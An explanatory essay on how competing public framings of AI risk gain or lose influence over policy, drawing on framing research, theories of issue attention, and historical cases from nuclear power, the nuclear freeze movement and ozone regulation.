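# How competing public framings of AI risk rise and fall, and what shapes policy

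## What a framing is and how it can reach policy

Politicians, companies, researchers and campaigners have variously described artificial intelligence (AI) to the public as a threat to human survival, a source of harm already under way, a contest with China, a driver of economic growth, and a tool that makes people more capable. Scholars call these rival descriptions frames, or framings. Each suggests a different sort of law or budget, and governments have taken up some far more readily than others. Most of the research that helps explain why is older than the AI debate and comes from communication studies, the sociology of social movements, and political science research on why governments act on some problems and leave others alone for decades.

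### Frames and their parts

A common starting point is the definition by the communication scholar Entman (1993) in *Framing*. To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that favours a particular reading. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. In his example, the Cold War frame in American foreign news, reporters treated certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the answer.

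What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman noted that before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians and journalists debated whether to respond to Iraq's occupation of Kuwait with war soon, or with sanctions first and war probably later. Hardly anyone in the political elite argued for negotiation, so journalists did not treat it as news. As a result, few people came to favour it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A framing can therefore affect policy without changing anyone's mind, by limiting the options that people take seriously.

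Five framings recur in the debate about AI:

- The existential-risk framing presents AI as something that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The usual culprits are developers who build ever more capable systems without knowing how to control them, and the usual remedies are licences, outside testing, international limits or a halt.
- The present-harms framing is about damage already occurring or close at hand, such as job loss, harm to children, bias or fraud. People who use it tend to blame particular companies and products, and to ask for liability, bans on specific uses, or help for those who lose out.
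- In the innovation framing, AI is a source of growth and productivity, and the problem is whatever slows it down. Government's job is then to fund research, ease construction and keep the rules light.
- The competition framing presents AI as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China. Its advocates favour subsidies and export controls, and tend to treat domestic restrictions as a gift to the rival.
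- The augmentation framing presents AI as a tool that extends what people can do. The task of policy is to steer it towards helping people and away from replacing them, for instance through research funding, taxes or workplace rules.

Speakers combine these framings freely, and some combinations support conflicting policies. Someone who believes in both extinction risk and a race with China has one reason to slow AI development and another to speed it up.

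Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide the framing that social movements do into three tasks. Diagnostic framing covers what is wrong and who is to blame. Prognostic framing, or more plainly "response framing", covers what to do about it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. The diagnosis tends to narrow the range of responses that look reasonable, but it does not determine which one people choose. American opponents of the death penalty agreed on what was wrong but split between people who wanted abolition and lawyers who wanted to save their clients one at a time. Movements can also split over blame. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, peace groups fought bitterly over whether the main cause of the danger was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both of the superpowers.

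Proposing a response specific enough for someone to act on seems to matter a great deal. *The Outcomes of Homeless Mobilization* (Cress and Snow, 2000) compared fifteen American organisations working on behalf of homeless people and found that clear diagnostic and response frames were the most important factor in whether an organisation got what it wanted. Blaming "the government" for homelessness was vague, while identifying shelter conditions as the problem and calling on service providers to correct them was clear. The sample is small, but the finding suggests a weakness in the existential-risk framing, whose advocates share a diagnosis but disagree about the response, with proposals ranging from reporting rules to a worldwide halt.

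Benford and Snow call a frame's power to win people over "resonance" and trace it to the frame's credibility and its closeness to the audience's lives. Credibility depends on whether the advocates' conduct matches their claims, whether the audience can point to evidence in the world, and whether the speakers have standing. Closeness depends on how much the audience cares about the values at stake, and on whether the frame fits their everyday experience and the stories their culture already tells. By these criteria, the existential-risk framing does badly on everyday experience, since nobody has lived through what it describes, whereas most adults have seen job loss up close. The head of an AI company who warns of catastrophe while building the technology also has an obvious consistency problem. The framing does well on familiar stories, because tales of creations that turn on their makers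 are very old.

The checklist is easier to apply after a frame has succeeded than before. Benford and Snow propose most of its items as hypotheses, and they note that few researchers had studied failed framing attempts. One of the cases they review is also evidence against the whole approach. Valocchi, a sociologist of the American civil rights movement, found that its "rights" frame won because of who controlled the funding and which organisations political elites favoured or repressed, not because it resonated more than its competitors.

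Activists in the disarmament movement who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They kept going by telling each other that they had a duty to act. This finding is about the campaigners, but psychologists have also run many experiments on how audiences respond to frightening messages.

### What happens when frames compete

In the most famous framing experiment, which Entman reports, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The certain option drew 72 per cent. It drew 22 per cent among other participants, who read the same option worded as 400 people dying.

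Each framing of AI brings up different considerations, so the framings are not just different descriptions of the same choice. Entman's closer parallel is a survey on AIDS, in which a majority backed the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Answering differently when reminded of a different thing you care about is not obviously irrational, but it makes it hard to determine what the public thinks. If one framing of a proposal gets 40 per cent approval, another 50 and a third 60, Entman saw no neutral way to pick the true figure, because people would first have to agree on which framing was fair. The same problem applies to interpreting any single poll on AI regulation.

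Early experiments mostly gave each participant one frame, but in politics people tend to hear from both sides. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the American political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames on two issues, a proposal to manage urban growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally. They first had other people rate how effective various arguments were, then picked strong and weak ones for each side. On urban growth, the strong argument in favour was preserving open space and the strong argument against was economic cost. A weak argument against was that voters lacked the competence to decide such things. They then randomly assigned adults and students to read no argument, one argument, the same argument repeated, or a mixture from both sides, and asked for their opinion.

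A single strong argument clearly shifted opinion, while a weak one had little effect. Repetition also added little, so an argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. When people read strong arguments on both sides, the effects roughly cancelled out, and average opinion stayed close to that of people who had read nothing. When a strong argument was paired with a weak opposing one, opinion moved toward the strong argument's side. In some cases the weak argument pushed opinion away from the side it supported, because people who thought about it reacted against it.

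According to Chong and Druckman, an argument is strong only if the consideration it raises meets three conditions. The person must already understand it (available), it must come to mind at the moment of judgement (accessible), and it must seem relevant and weighty for the particular issue (applicable). A consideration can meet all three without being true, and in a companion review, *Framing Theory* (2007), they warned that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or prejudice. The account is also somewhat circular, because they identified strong arguments by asking people which arguments were effective. Their experiments are therefore good evidence about what happens when strong and weak frames meet, but little help in predicting which framing of AI will be strong.

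In their second study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), participants read messages about the Patriot Act (the American anti-terrorism law of 2001) or about urban growth in sessions held days or weeks apart. Most people gave the greatest weight to the last message they read, because much of the earlier message's effect had worn off. But people who made up their minds as they read held on to their first opinion and discounted later arguments. Chong and Druckman prompted some participants to read this way by asking them to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support, while others rated only how "dynamic" the wording was.

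So the effect usually decays in casual readers, which most people are on most issues, but not always completely. Most of the persuasive effect of campaign advertising fades fast, yet in American presidential races some of it lasts at least six weeks. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby had members of the public and a sample of political and policy professionals read opinion pieces. They found shifts in opinion of about half a point on a seven-point scale that lasted at least a month. An opinion piece makes a full argument with facts in it, which may be why its effect lasts longer than a slogan's. The participants also did not get an equally good piece from the other side a week later.

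A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how these findings fit together. In it, pollsters ask seven large, randomly chosen groups about a proposal to license the developers of the most powerful AI systems.

| What the group read | Support for licensing (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| A strong argument for | 62% |
| A strong argument against | 38% |
| Both at the same time | 50% |
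| The argument for, with the poll three weeks later | 53% |
| The argument for, then the argument against three weeks later | 41% |
| The argument against, then the argument for three weeks later | 59% |

The framing effect, meaning the change in opinion that comes from presenting the same issue differently, is 62 − 50 = 12 points. After three weeks, 3 of the 12 points are left, which matches a half-life of ten and a half days (12 × ½ × ½ = 3). People in the last two rows have read the same two arguments but end up 18 points apart, only because of the order. These calculations assume that effects add up and that people read casually. With numbers like these, a campaign that peaks a month before the vote achieves rather little unless it uses that month to get something that does not fade, such as a bill, an agency or a party's commitment.

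### Four accounts of attention

Experimenters present the issue to their participants, but outside the laboratory someone has to bring it to the public's attention, in competition with everything else in the news. Four accounts of how that happens have shaped most later work.

The economist Anthony Downs gave the simplest one in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He called it the issue-attention cycle, and it has five stages:

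1. A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are worried, but the public is not paying attention. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this stage than later, when people had begun to care.
2. A dramatic event brings the problem to public notice. People feel alarm, together with a rather cheerful confidence that society can fix it.
3. They discover what fixing it would cost, in money and in arrangements from which many of them benefit.
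4. Interest drains away. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the solution, some are simply bored, and by now another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. The issue passes into what Matthew Cahn, a political scientist, quotes as "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

Downs was less pessimistic about results than this sequence suggests. He pointed out that agencies and programmes created during the excitement tend to survive it. Peters and Hogwood tested part of the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) and found that organisational activity in government was highest during or immediately after the peak of public concern. That fits Downs, and it means advocates have limited time to turn attention into anything lasting. Later critics have complained that he proposed too many stages and neglected how one issue can raise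 or reduce attention to another.

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) started from that second complaint in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treating public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures, courts and charities are arenas with a limited carrying capacity, so problems compete for their pages, hearings and staff time. Editors and politicians favour dramatic and novel problems, and audiences tire of material they have seen before, so advocates have to keep supplying fresh drama. Success in one arena makes success in others more likely, as when a hearing produces headlines that lead to another hearing. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarise it, a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. Rival definitions of the same problem also compete.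 Hilgartner and Bosk expected successive waves of definitions, so "AI" could stay on front pages for years while the danger most people associated with it changed from extinction to job loss.

The political scientist John Kingdon studied what officials take seriously, as distinct from what the public notices. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington, and describes three streams that run mostly independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to deal with, because a statistic has worsened or because of a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that draws attention to a problem. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals for years, and the survivors are those that look workable, affordable and acceptable to other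 specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. Now and then a policy window opens, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political situation coincide. Somebody then has to join the three together. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and observed that they often have a favourite solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. If they are slow, the window closes because officials feel they have done enough, the minister leaves, or the next event comes along.

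In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues over decades. They argued that most of the time a small circle of agencies, legislators and interest groups controls a policy area, and a favourable public image of the policy protects that control. Critics get small adjustments at best, because the institutions absorb pressure. Eventually opponents may attach a different image to the same subject and take their case to a new venue, such as a court, another committee or a state government, where the old circle has less influence. The new image attracts more venues, which spread it further, so change can be very fast, as it was for American civilian nuclear power. A new arrangement then forms and stability returns. Baumgartner and Jones also distinguished surges in attention driven by enthusiasm, which lead governments to set up new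 bodies to promote the subject with little scrutiny, from those driven by criticism, which break up existing bodies.

If an AI system caused a serious accident that dominated the news for a month, Downs would expect alarm, a burst of official activity, and then disillusionment as the drawbacks of regulation became clear. Hilgartner and Bosk would ask what else was in the news, and would expect a fight over what sort of accident it was: a defective product, an early sign of losing control, or a result of racing China. Kingdon would say the outcome depends mostly on work done before the accident, and would expect little to happen if there were no draft bill that officials regarded as workable. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a minor adjustment, as follows most events, but would allow for a small chance of very large change if the accident ruined AI's public image and gave previously excluded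 institutions authority over it.

These four accounts disagree in several ways. Downs argues that people turn away from a problem because they learn what solving it would cost, whereas Hilgartner and Bosk argue that attention would move on even if the solution were cheap. Kingdon attributes a good deal to luck and individual skill. Baumgartner and Jones see a regular pattern over many decades and issues, though they cannot predict when the next break will come. They also depart from the simplest reading of Downs by arguing that a short burst of attention can rearrange institutions for a generation. All four accounts are hard to refute. For example, a policy window is much easier to identify after a law has passed, so Kingdon's account is more useful as advice to have a bill ready than as a forecast.

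### Support and salience

Support is what people think of a proposal, and salience is how important they think the issue is compared with others. (Entman used "salient" differently, for whatever is noticeable within a text.) Pollsters measure support by describing a policy and asking whether people favour it. They usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. This is a rough measure, because people may care a lot about an issue without seeing it as a current problem. Still, support and salience can differ widely, and pollsters can't detect the difference from a support question, because they have just raised the issue by asking it.

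A proposal with 80 per cent support can therefore fail. In another invented example, a legislator has 1,000 voters, of whom 800 favour a bill and 200 oppose it. Only 2 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the bill, or 16 people, compared with 15 per cent of the opponents, or 30 people. Backing the bill would lose the legislator a net 14 votes, so one who cared only about re-election would oppose it. If the opponents also include an industry that pays for advertisements, the loss grows. Something close to this happened in the United States Senate in April 2013, when a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed, although well over 80 per cent of Americans supported it in polls.

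How strongly the public feels about an issue only partly determines whether it reaches policy, as the Senate's 60-vote threshold shows. A legislature has limited time, and leaders spend it on issues that voters or donors bring up unprompted. People who agree that "the government should regulate AI" may also disagree about every actual bill. And in Kingdon's account, a popular idea is not a serious candidate for policy until a specialist has turned it into a workable proposal.

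Governments still make policy on issues with low salience. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies do best on issues that voters ignore, because politicians then defer to people with expertise and an interest in the outcome. Salience therefore matters more for some framings than for others. A framing whose backers already have access to officials, as is often true of growth and national competition, can lead to government funding with little public attention. A framing that supports restraining a well-organised industry probably needs the public to keep caring until the vote.

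### How fatigue and backlash would show up

Fatigue is a fall in attention or response after repeated exposure to a message. Backlash is active opposition provoked by the message or by the people who deliver it. Commentators often say that the public is tired of a message or has turned against it, and they often treat the two as the same thing, although they produce different evidence.

The cleanest test for fatigue is to randomly vary how many times people see a message. If the first exposure raises support by 6 points, the second by 2 more and the third by nothing, people are tiring of the message or have taken in all they are going to. Backlash would leave people who received the message less supportive than people who received nothing. An average can hide backlash within one group. If a message raises support by 8 points among one party's voters and lowers it by 8 among the other's, and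 the groups are the same size, the average effect is zero even though the message has split the public.

The evidence is less clear outside experiments. Fatigue should appear as a fall in news coverage, web searches, donations and the number of people who name the issue as an important problem, while campaigners keep sending messages at the same rate. If campaigners have also become less active, the fall may be ordinary decay, and if a war or recession has begun, that event may have displaced the issue. Support for government action can stay flat throughout, because people who are tired of hearing about a danger may still tell a pollster that the government should act on it.

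Backlash should appear as new opposition: opposing groups form and receive money, legislators introduce bills to undo earlier ones, and trust in the messengers drops. This opposition has to follow the framing and respond to it. Opponents who would have fought a regulation anyway because it costs them money are not reacting to its framing. If the other side persuades people with a strong argument of its own, that is ordinary competition between frames rather than backlash.

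Backlash among individual readers may be rarer than its reputation suggests. Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) found none in three large survey experiments; people given information against their views tended to move a little towards it. When opinion on an issue does split, a likelier cause is the partisan cue, a signal from a party or its leader about which side supporters should take. If so, polls would show the gap between the parties opening after the leader speaks, even if the warnings themselves had been circulating unchanged for months.

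## Nuclear power and nuclear war, 1945–1991

Nuclear technology is probably the closest precedent for the public argument about AI. For decades governments promoted it as a source of almost unlimited progress to people who knew it could also destroy their cities, and campaigners fought over both power stations and weapons. In the United States, the nuclear power industry stopped expanding even though its opponents never had an overwhelming majority. Opponents of the arms race had about 70 per cent support in polls, but Congress never enacted their main proposal.

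### The peaceful atom

In December 1953 President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity. The next year Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". According to *Three Strikes and Out* (Ebinger, 2016), Americans have seen nuclear energy ever since either as Strauss did or as a Faustian bargain.

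Del Pero (2015), in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’*, argues that the promise of peaceful nuclear power calmed fear of the bomb, because it let people weigh the atom's power to create against its power to destroy and trust experts to manage both. That promise appealed to nearly everyone. Even the Port Huron Statement of 1962, a founding document of the student left, looked forward to small communities running on nuclear energy.

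This enthusiasm influenced policy well before there were many commercial plants. Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954. In 1957, after insurers had declined to cover the risk, it capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. Only a handful of commercial plants were running in the early 1960s, and the boom came later in the decade. By Del Pero's figures, utilities committed to 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, and to 68 between 1966 and 1968.

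The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani catalogued how American media presented all this in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They went through television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated columns from 1945 to the aftermath of the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They sorted the material into seven "packages", each with a central idea and a stock of images that call it to mind:

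- Progress: nuclear power is part of society's commitment to technology and growth.
- Energy independence: it frees the country from foreign oil. This one became prominent after the 1973 oil embargo.
- Public accountability: the companies put profit before safety, and officials who ought to control them do not.
- Soft paths: large central power stations suit a wasteful and undemocratic society, and people should choose conservation and small-scale energy instead.
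- Not cost-effective: whatever its other merits, it is a bad investment.
- Runaway: people have started something they can't control.
- Devil's bargain: the benefits are real, and so is the price that will eventually fall due.

Until the late 1960s, the "progress" framing had almost no competition. Gamson and Modigliani's best evidence is the coverage of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, which suffered a partial meltdown in October 1966. The national media paid the accident very little attention because journalists had no familiar story about dangerous reactors to fit it into. Gamson and Modigliani also found that "soft paths", the framing many activists cared about most, got almost no coverage even after opposition had grown, while "public accountability" got much more. Campaigners could interest reporters in nuclear power's faults but had little influence over which of their arguments reached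 the public.

### The turn came before Three Mile Island

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly relies heavily on this case. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), they measured the shift by coding the titles of articles on civilian nuclear power in an index of popular American magazines. Favourable titles predominated through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, but critical ones outnumbered them by about 1970, nearly a decade before the accident at Three Mile Island. Congressional hearings also became more frequent and more critical, and they spread beyond the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, where the industry had many supporters. Titles are a crude measure of what articles say, but the regulators' own records show a break at about the same time.

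Benson (2022) assembled those records in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*. The "triangle" was the electric utilities, the AEC (which both promoted and regulated the industry) and the Joint Committee. Opponents took their case to institutions outside it. In 1971 residents near the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a federal court ruling that the AEC had to assess environmental effects itself instead of relying on the utility's account. The AEC's new chairman told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles. The AEC chose not to appeal, and licensing stopped for eighteen months. At later hearings on emergency cooling, activists accused the AEC of intimidating its own engineers who had doubts. Congress then abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

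Construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling and 33 months for applications filed after it. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot account for the whole increase. From the 1970s, liberal states were also more inclined to intervene in federal licensing cases, and cases with more state involvement took longer.

Opponents could affect reactor licensing even when they lost the technical argument. Benson cites a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, who found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections, but that cases with objections about accident safety took about eleven months longer. Cohen attributed the delay mainly to regulators' own uncertainty about safety, and thought procedural stalling mostly failed. Benson adds that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews later reported fewer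 minor safety incidents, but says his data can't establish cause.

Public opinion lagged behind the magazines and the courts. In a 1971 poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (1994), 58 per cent of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community. Supporters of building more plants generally outnumbered opponents through the 1970s, and opponents became a lasting majority only in the 1980s.

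Reactor orders did not follow press tone closely either. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, a record, when the magazines had been mostly critical for several years. They ordered four in 1975, two in 1978 and then none for nearly three decades, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. The collapse coincides much better with the oil shock, which slowed growth in electricity demand, and with rising interest rates and construction costs. New safety rules caused some of the rise in costs, so the change in framing probably contributed through those rules. But utilities seem to have tolerated bad publicity as long as they expected to make money.

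The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 was a partial meltdown that released little radiation. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the reactor fleet. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that utilities ordered only two reactors in 1978. Their claim is more plausible for reactors that utilities had already planned or started building, since the other 60 per cent of cancellations came after the accident, but high interest rates and weak demand hurt those projects too.

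Three Mile Island entrenched nuclear power's bad image. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how runaway technology and public accountability became the main ways of interpreting the news, with a *Time* cover headed "Nuclear Nightmare", and how journalists then looked for bad management at other plants. But in a national poll reported by Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, one person in four accused the press of greatly exaggerating the danger.

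*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that earlier discussion and fiction shaped the response to the accident, so people worried about AI should lay the groundwork before an accident happens. The contrast with Fermi supports this, but Three Mile Island also involved days of public confusion and tens of thousands of people leaving their homes, which Fermi did not. France complicates the lesson further, because it also had a substantial anti-nuclear movement but kept building reactors through the 1980s, since its protesters had no comparable set of courts, states and rival committees to appeal to.

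### The freeze

Fear of nuclear weapons was intense in the late 1950s and early 1960s, but subsided after a 1963 treaty moved most nuclear tests underground. It returned around 1980, as relations with the Soviet Union broke down, NATO prepared to put new missiles in Europe, and members of the Reagan administration talked about surviving a nuclear war.

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, turned the fear into a specific proposal. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* (1980) asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify what the other was doing. People could form an opinion on this "freeze" without understanding the technical details of missiles. Because both countries would stop together, opponents also found it harder to call the idea surrender. In June 1982 as many as a million people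 rallied for disarmament in New York. That year ten states held referendums on the freeze, and voters approved it in nine.

The freeze had less success in Congress. In August 1982 the House of Representatives chose Reagan's alternative over the freeze by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but only after members had amended it so that the freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October by 58 to 40. Walter Mondale supported the freeze in his 1984 presidential campaign and lost 49 states.

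The freeze had a clear response frame, so its difficulties had a different cause from the one Cress and Snow's study of homeless organisations would suggest. Part of the trouble was that supporting it committed people to very little. A member of Congress could vote for a non-binding resolution, tell worried voters so, and vote for the missiles a few weeks later. Many people who favoured a freeze also voted for Reagan, presumably because they cared more about the economy or trusted him more on defence.

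On 23 March 1983, while the House was considering the freeze, Reagan called on scientists to build defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", a proposal that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. He accepted much of the movement's diagnosis, that it was intolerable to live under the threat of mutual destruction, but his response did not require trusting Moscow and would give defence contractors a great deal of work. Many physicists thought it could not work, but Congress gave it roughly $30 billion over the next decade. Fear of nuclear war did lead to a large budget, but for the response whose backers already controlled a government department.

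### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

On 30 October 1983, the day before the Senate rejected the nuclear freeze, the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of the Sunday magazine *Parade* that a nuclear war could severely cool the planet. *Nuclear Winter*, the scientific paper by Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December. It argued that soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for months, cooling the land and causing crops to fail. In its model, wars of several thousand megatons reduced light to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to −15 to −25°C. Even 100 megatons might have large effects if the bombs fell on cities. In a companion paper, biologists said they could not exclude human extinction. Sagan concluded that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger a climatic disaster.

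The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and got much milder cooling, closer to an autumn than a winter. They gave the apocalyptic version a "vanishingly low level of probability", but warned that the remaining cooling could still ruin harvests far from the fighting. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) used a modern climate model and again found severe cooling that lasted for years. A group at Los Alamos under Jon Reisner (2018) calculated that a regional war would put far less soot into the upper atmosphere than others had assumed. Researchers still disagree, mostly about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, which nobody can test at full scale.

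In a master's thesis on the campaign, Powell criticises Sagan's team for putting publicity ahead of the normal channels of scientific review. The criticism is partly fair, because the most frightening numbers reached millions of readers before other scientists had examined them, and sceptics could point to the later revisions. But there is little sign that the revisions reduced public support for disarmament. A more immediate problem was that officials could accept the science and reject Sagan's remedy. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter, if real, strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence.

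On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to an audience of about 100 million. Overpeck (2012) traces how the film became a national event, with weeks of coverage and critics who more or less called its makers unpatriotic.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They also felt less able to do anything about it, much as Benford and Snow reported of disarmament activists who dwelt on the danger. But they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. Press reports of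 other polls had suggested that the film had little effect, but those polls mostly asked about government policy.

Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the surrounding controversy. That is plausible, but it makes the film's own effect hard to isolate, because other news that week was also alarming. West Germany's parliament approved the new American missiles on 22 November, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on them. The survey also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did. At most, it is evidence that a frightening message can depress people and make them more willing to act at the same time, which simple versions of the theory that fear paralyses people don't allow for.

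The film came too late to affect the freeze votes, but Reagan saw it in October, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he resolved to do everything possible to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, a goal that could justify either arms control or more weapons.

### How much did the movement cause?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. The treaty went further than a freeze, at least for one class of weapon.

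The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the anti-nuclear movement much of the credit. Reagan had offered in 1981 to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner and others see this "zero option" as a concession to European protesters, who had already been demanding zero. Some of Reagan's advisers liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse, but Gorbachev eventually accepted it.

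John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Cold War* (2005), gives far more weight to Reagan, who he argues sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Admirers of Reagan's military build-up add that the protesters failed to keep the missiles out of Europe, and that without those missiles the Soviet Union would have had nothing to trade for. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates Reagan's change of course to around the start of 1984, before Gorbachev took power. She attributes it to his fright at the film, a Pentagon briefing on war plans, and a NATO exercise that Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparation for an attack. On the Soviet side, Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists in contact with Western colleagues helped persuade Gorbachev that he did not need to match Reagan's missile defence. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on missile defence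 a condition of the missile treaty, which removed the main obstacle to it. He later said that work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

The case that the movement influenced policy is strongest for Reagan's first term, when he faced an election and a restless Congress. The movement helps explain why he opened talks and softened his language, but the case is weaker for the treaty itself. By 1987 the freeze campaign had shrunk so much that it merged with an older peace group, and the largest change since 1983 was the Soviet Union's new leadership. Protest seems to have put the subject on the agenda and made an agreement politically attractive, while the leaders decided its terms.

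### Was it living memory?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the power of a message about the end of civilisation to move people in 1983 is a poor precedent for the existential-risk framing of AI, because people respond to dangers they can connect to their own experience. Extinction was the weakest theme in their own test of AI messages. In 1983 people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions had lived through the Second World War, so nuclear war was not abstract to them in the way an AI takeover is now.

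They cite no evidence that compares people with and without such memories, and the strong version of the claim looks wrong. The median American in 1983 was about 31, so most Americans had been born after the war, and few of the rest had seen a bombed city. The timing does not fit either. Memory of the war faded steadily from 1945, while protest against nuclear weapons rose in the late 1950s, almost disappeared for much of the 1960s and 1970s, and came back in the 1980s. More people remembered the war in 1972 than in 1982, but far fewer protested against nuclear weapons in 1972. New missiles, the breakdown in relations with Moscow and careless remarks by officials explain the revival much better.

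The best evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' argument comes from Western Europe. Some of the largest protests were in West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, where older people had lived through bombing. But NATO was planning to put the missiles in those countries, which could also explain the protests.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Americans too young in 1983 to remember Hiroshima still knew that a single bomb had destroyed a city, and they could see photographs of it. Nobody disputed that the weapons existed or that they would kill enormous numbers of people, so campaigners could spend their time on what to do about them. Nuclear winter had no precedent, but it was a predicted consequence of a war people already feared. Campaigners warning of human extinction from AI have no such undisputed event to cite, so they have to establish that the danger is real before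 they can argue about the remedy.

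## The ozone layer, climate change and the limits of alarm, 1974–2024

In 1974 two chemists warned that spray cans might be helping to destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima, but nobody had yet observed any damage to the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production of the main chemicals responsible. Climate change reached the front pages the following year and at first looked likely to follow the same course, but it became one of the most partisan issues in American politics.

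### From spray cans to Montreal

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland were writing about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in aerosols, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

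Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs, and people could switch to a pump or a roll-on at almost no cost. Many Americans did, and federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that these consumers mattered a good deal, because by making CFCs less profitable they weakened the industry's opposition to regulation and gave companies a reason to look for replacements.

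Interest then faded. Calculations in the early 1980s suggested that ozone loss would be smaller than scientists had feared, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. The spray-can ban stayed in force, much as Downs's attention cycle predicts.

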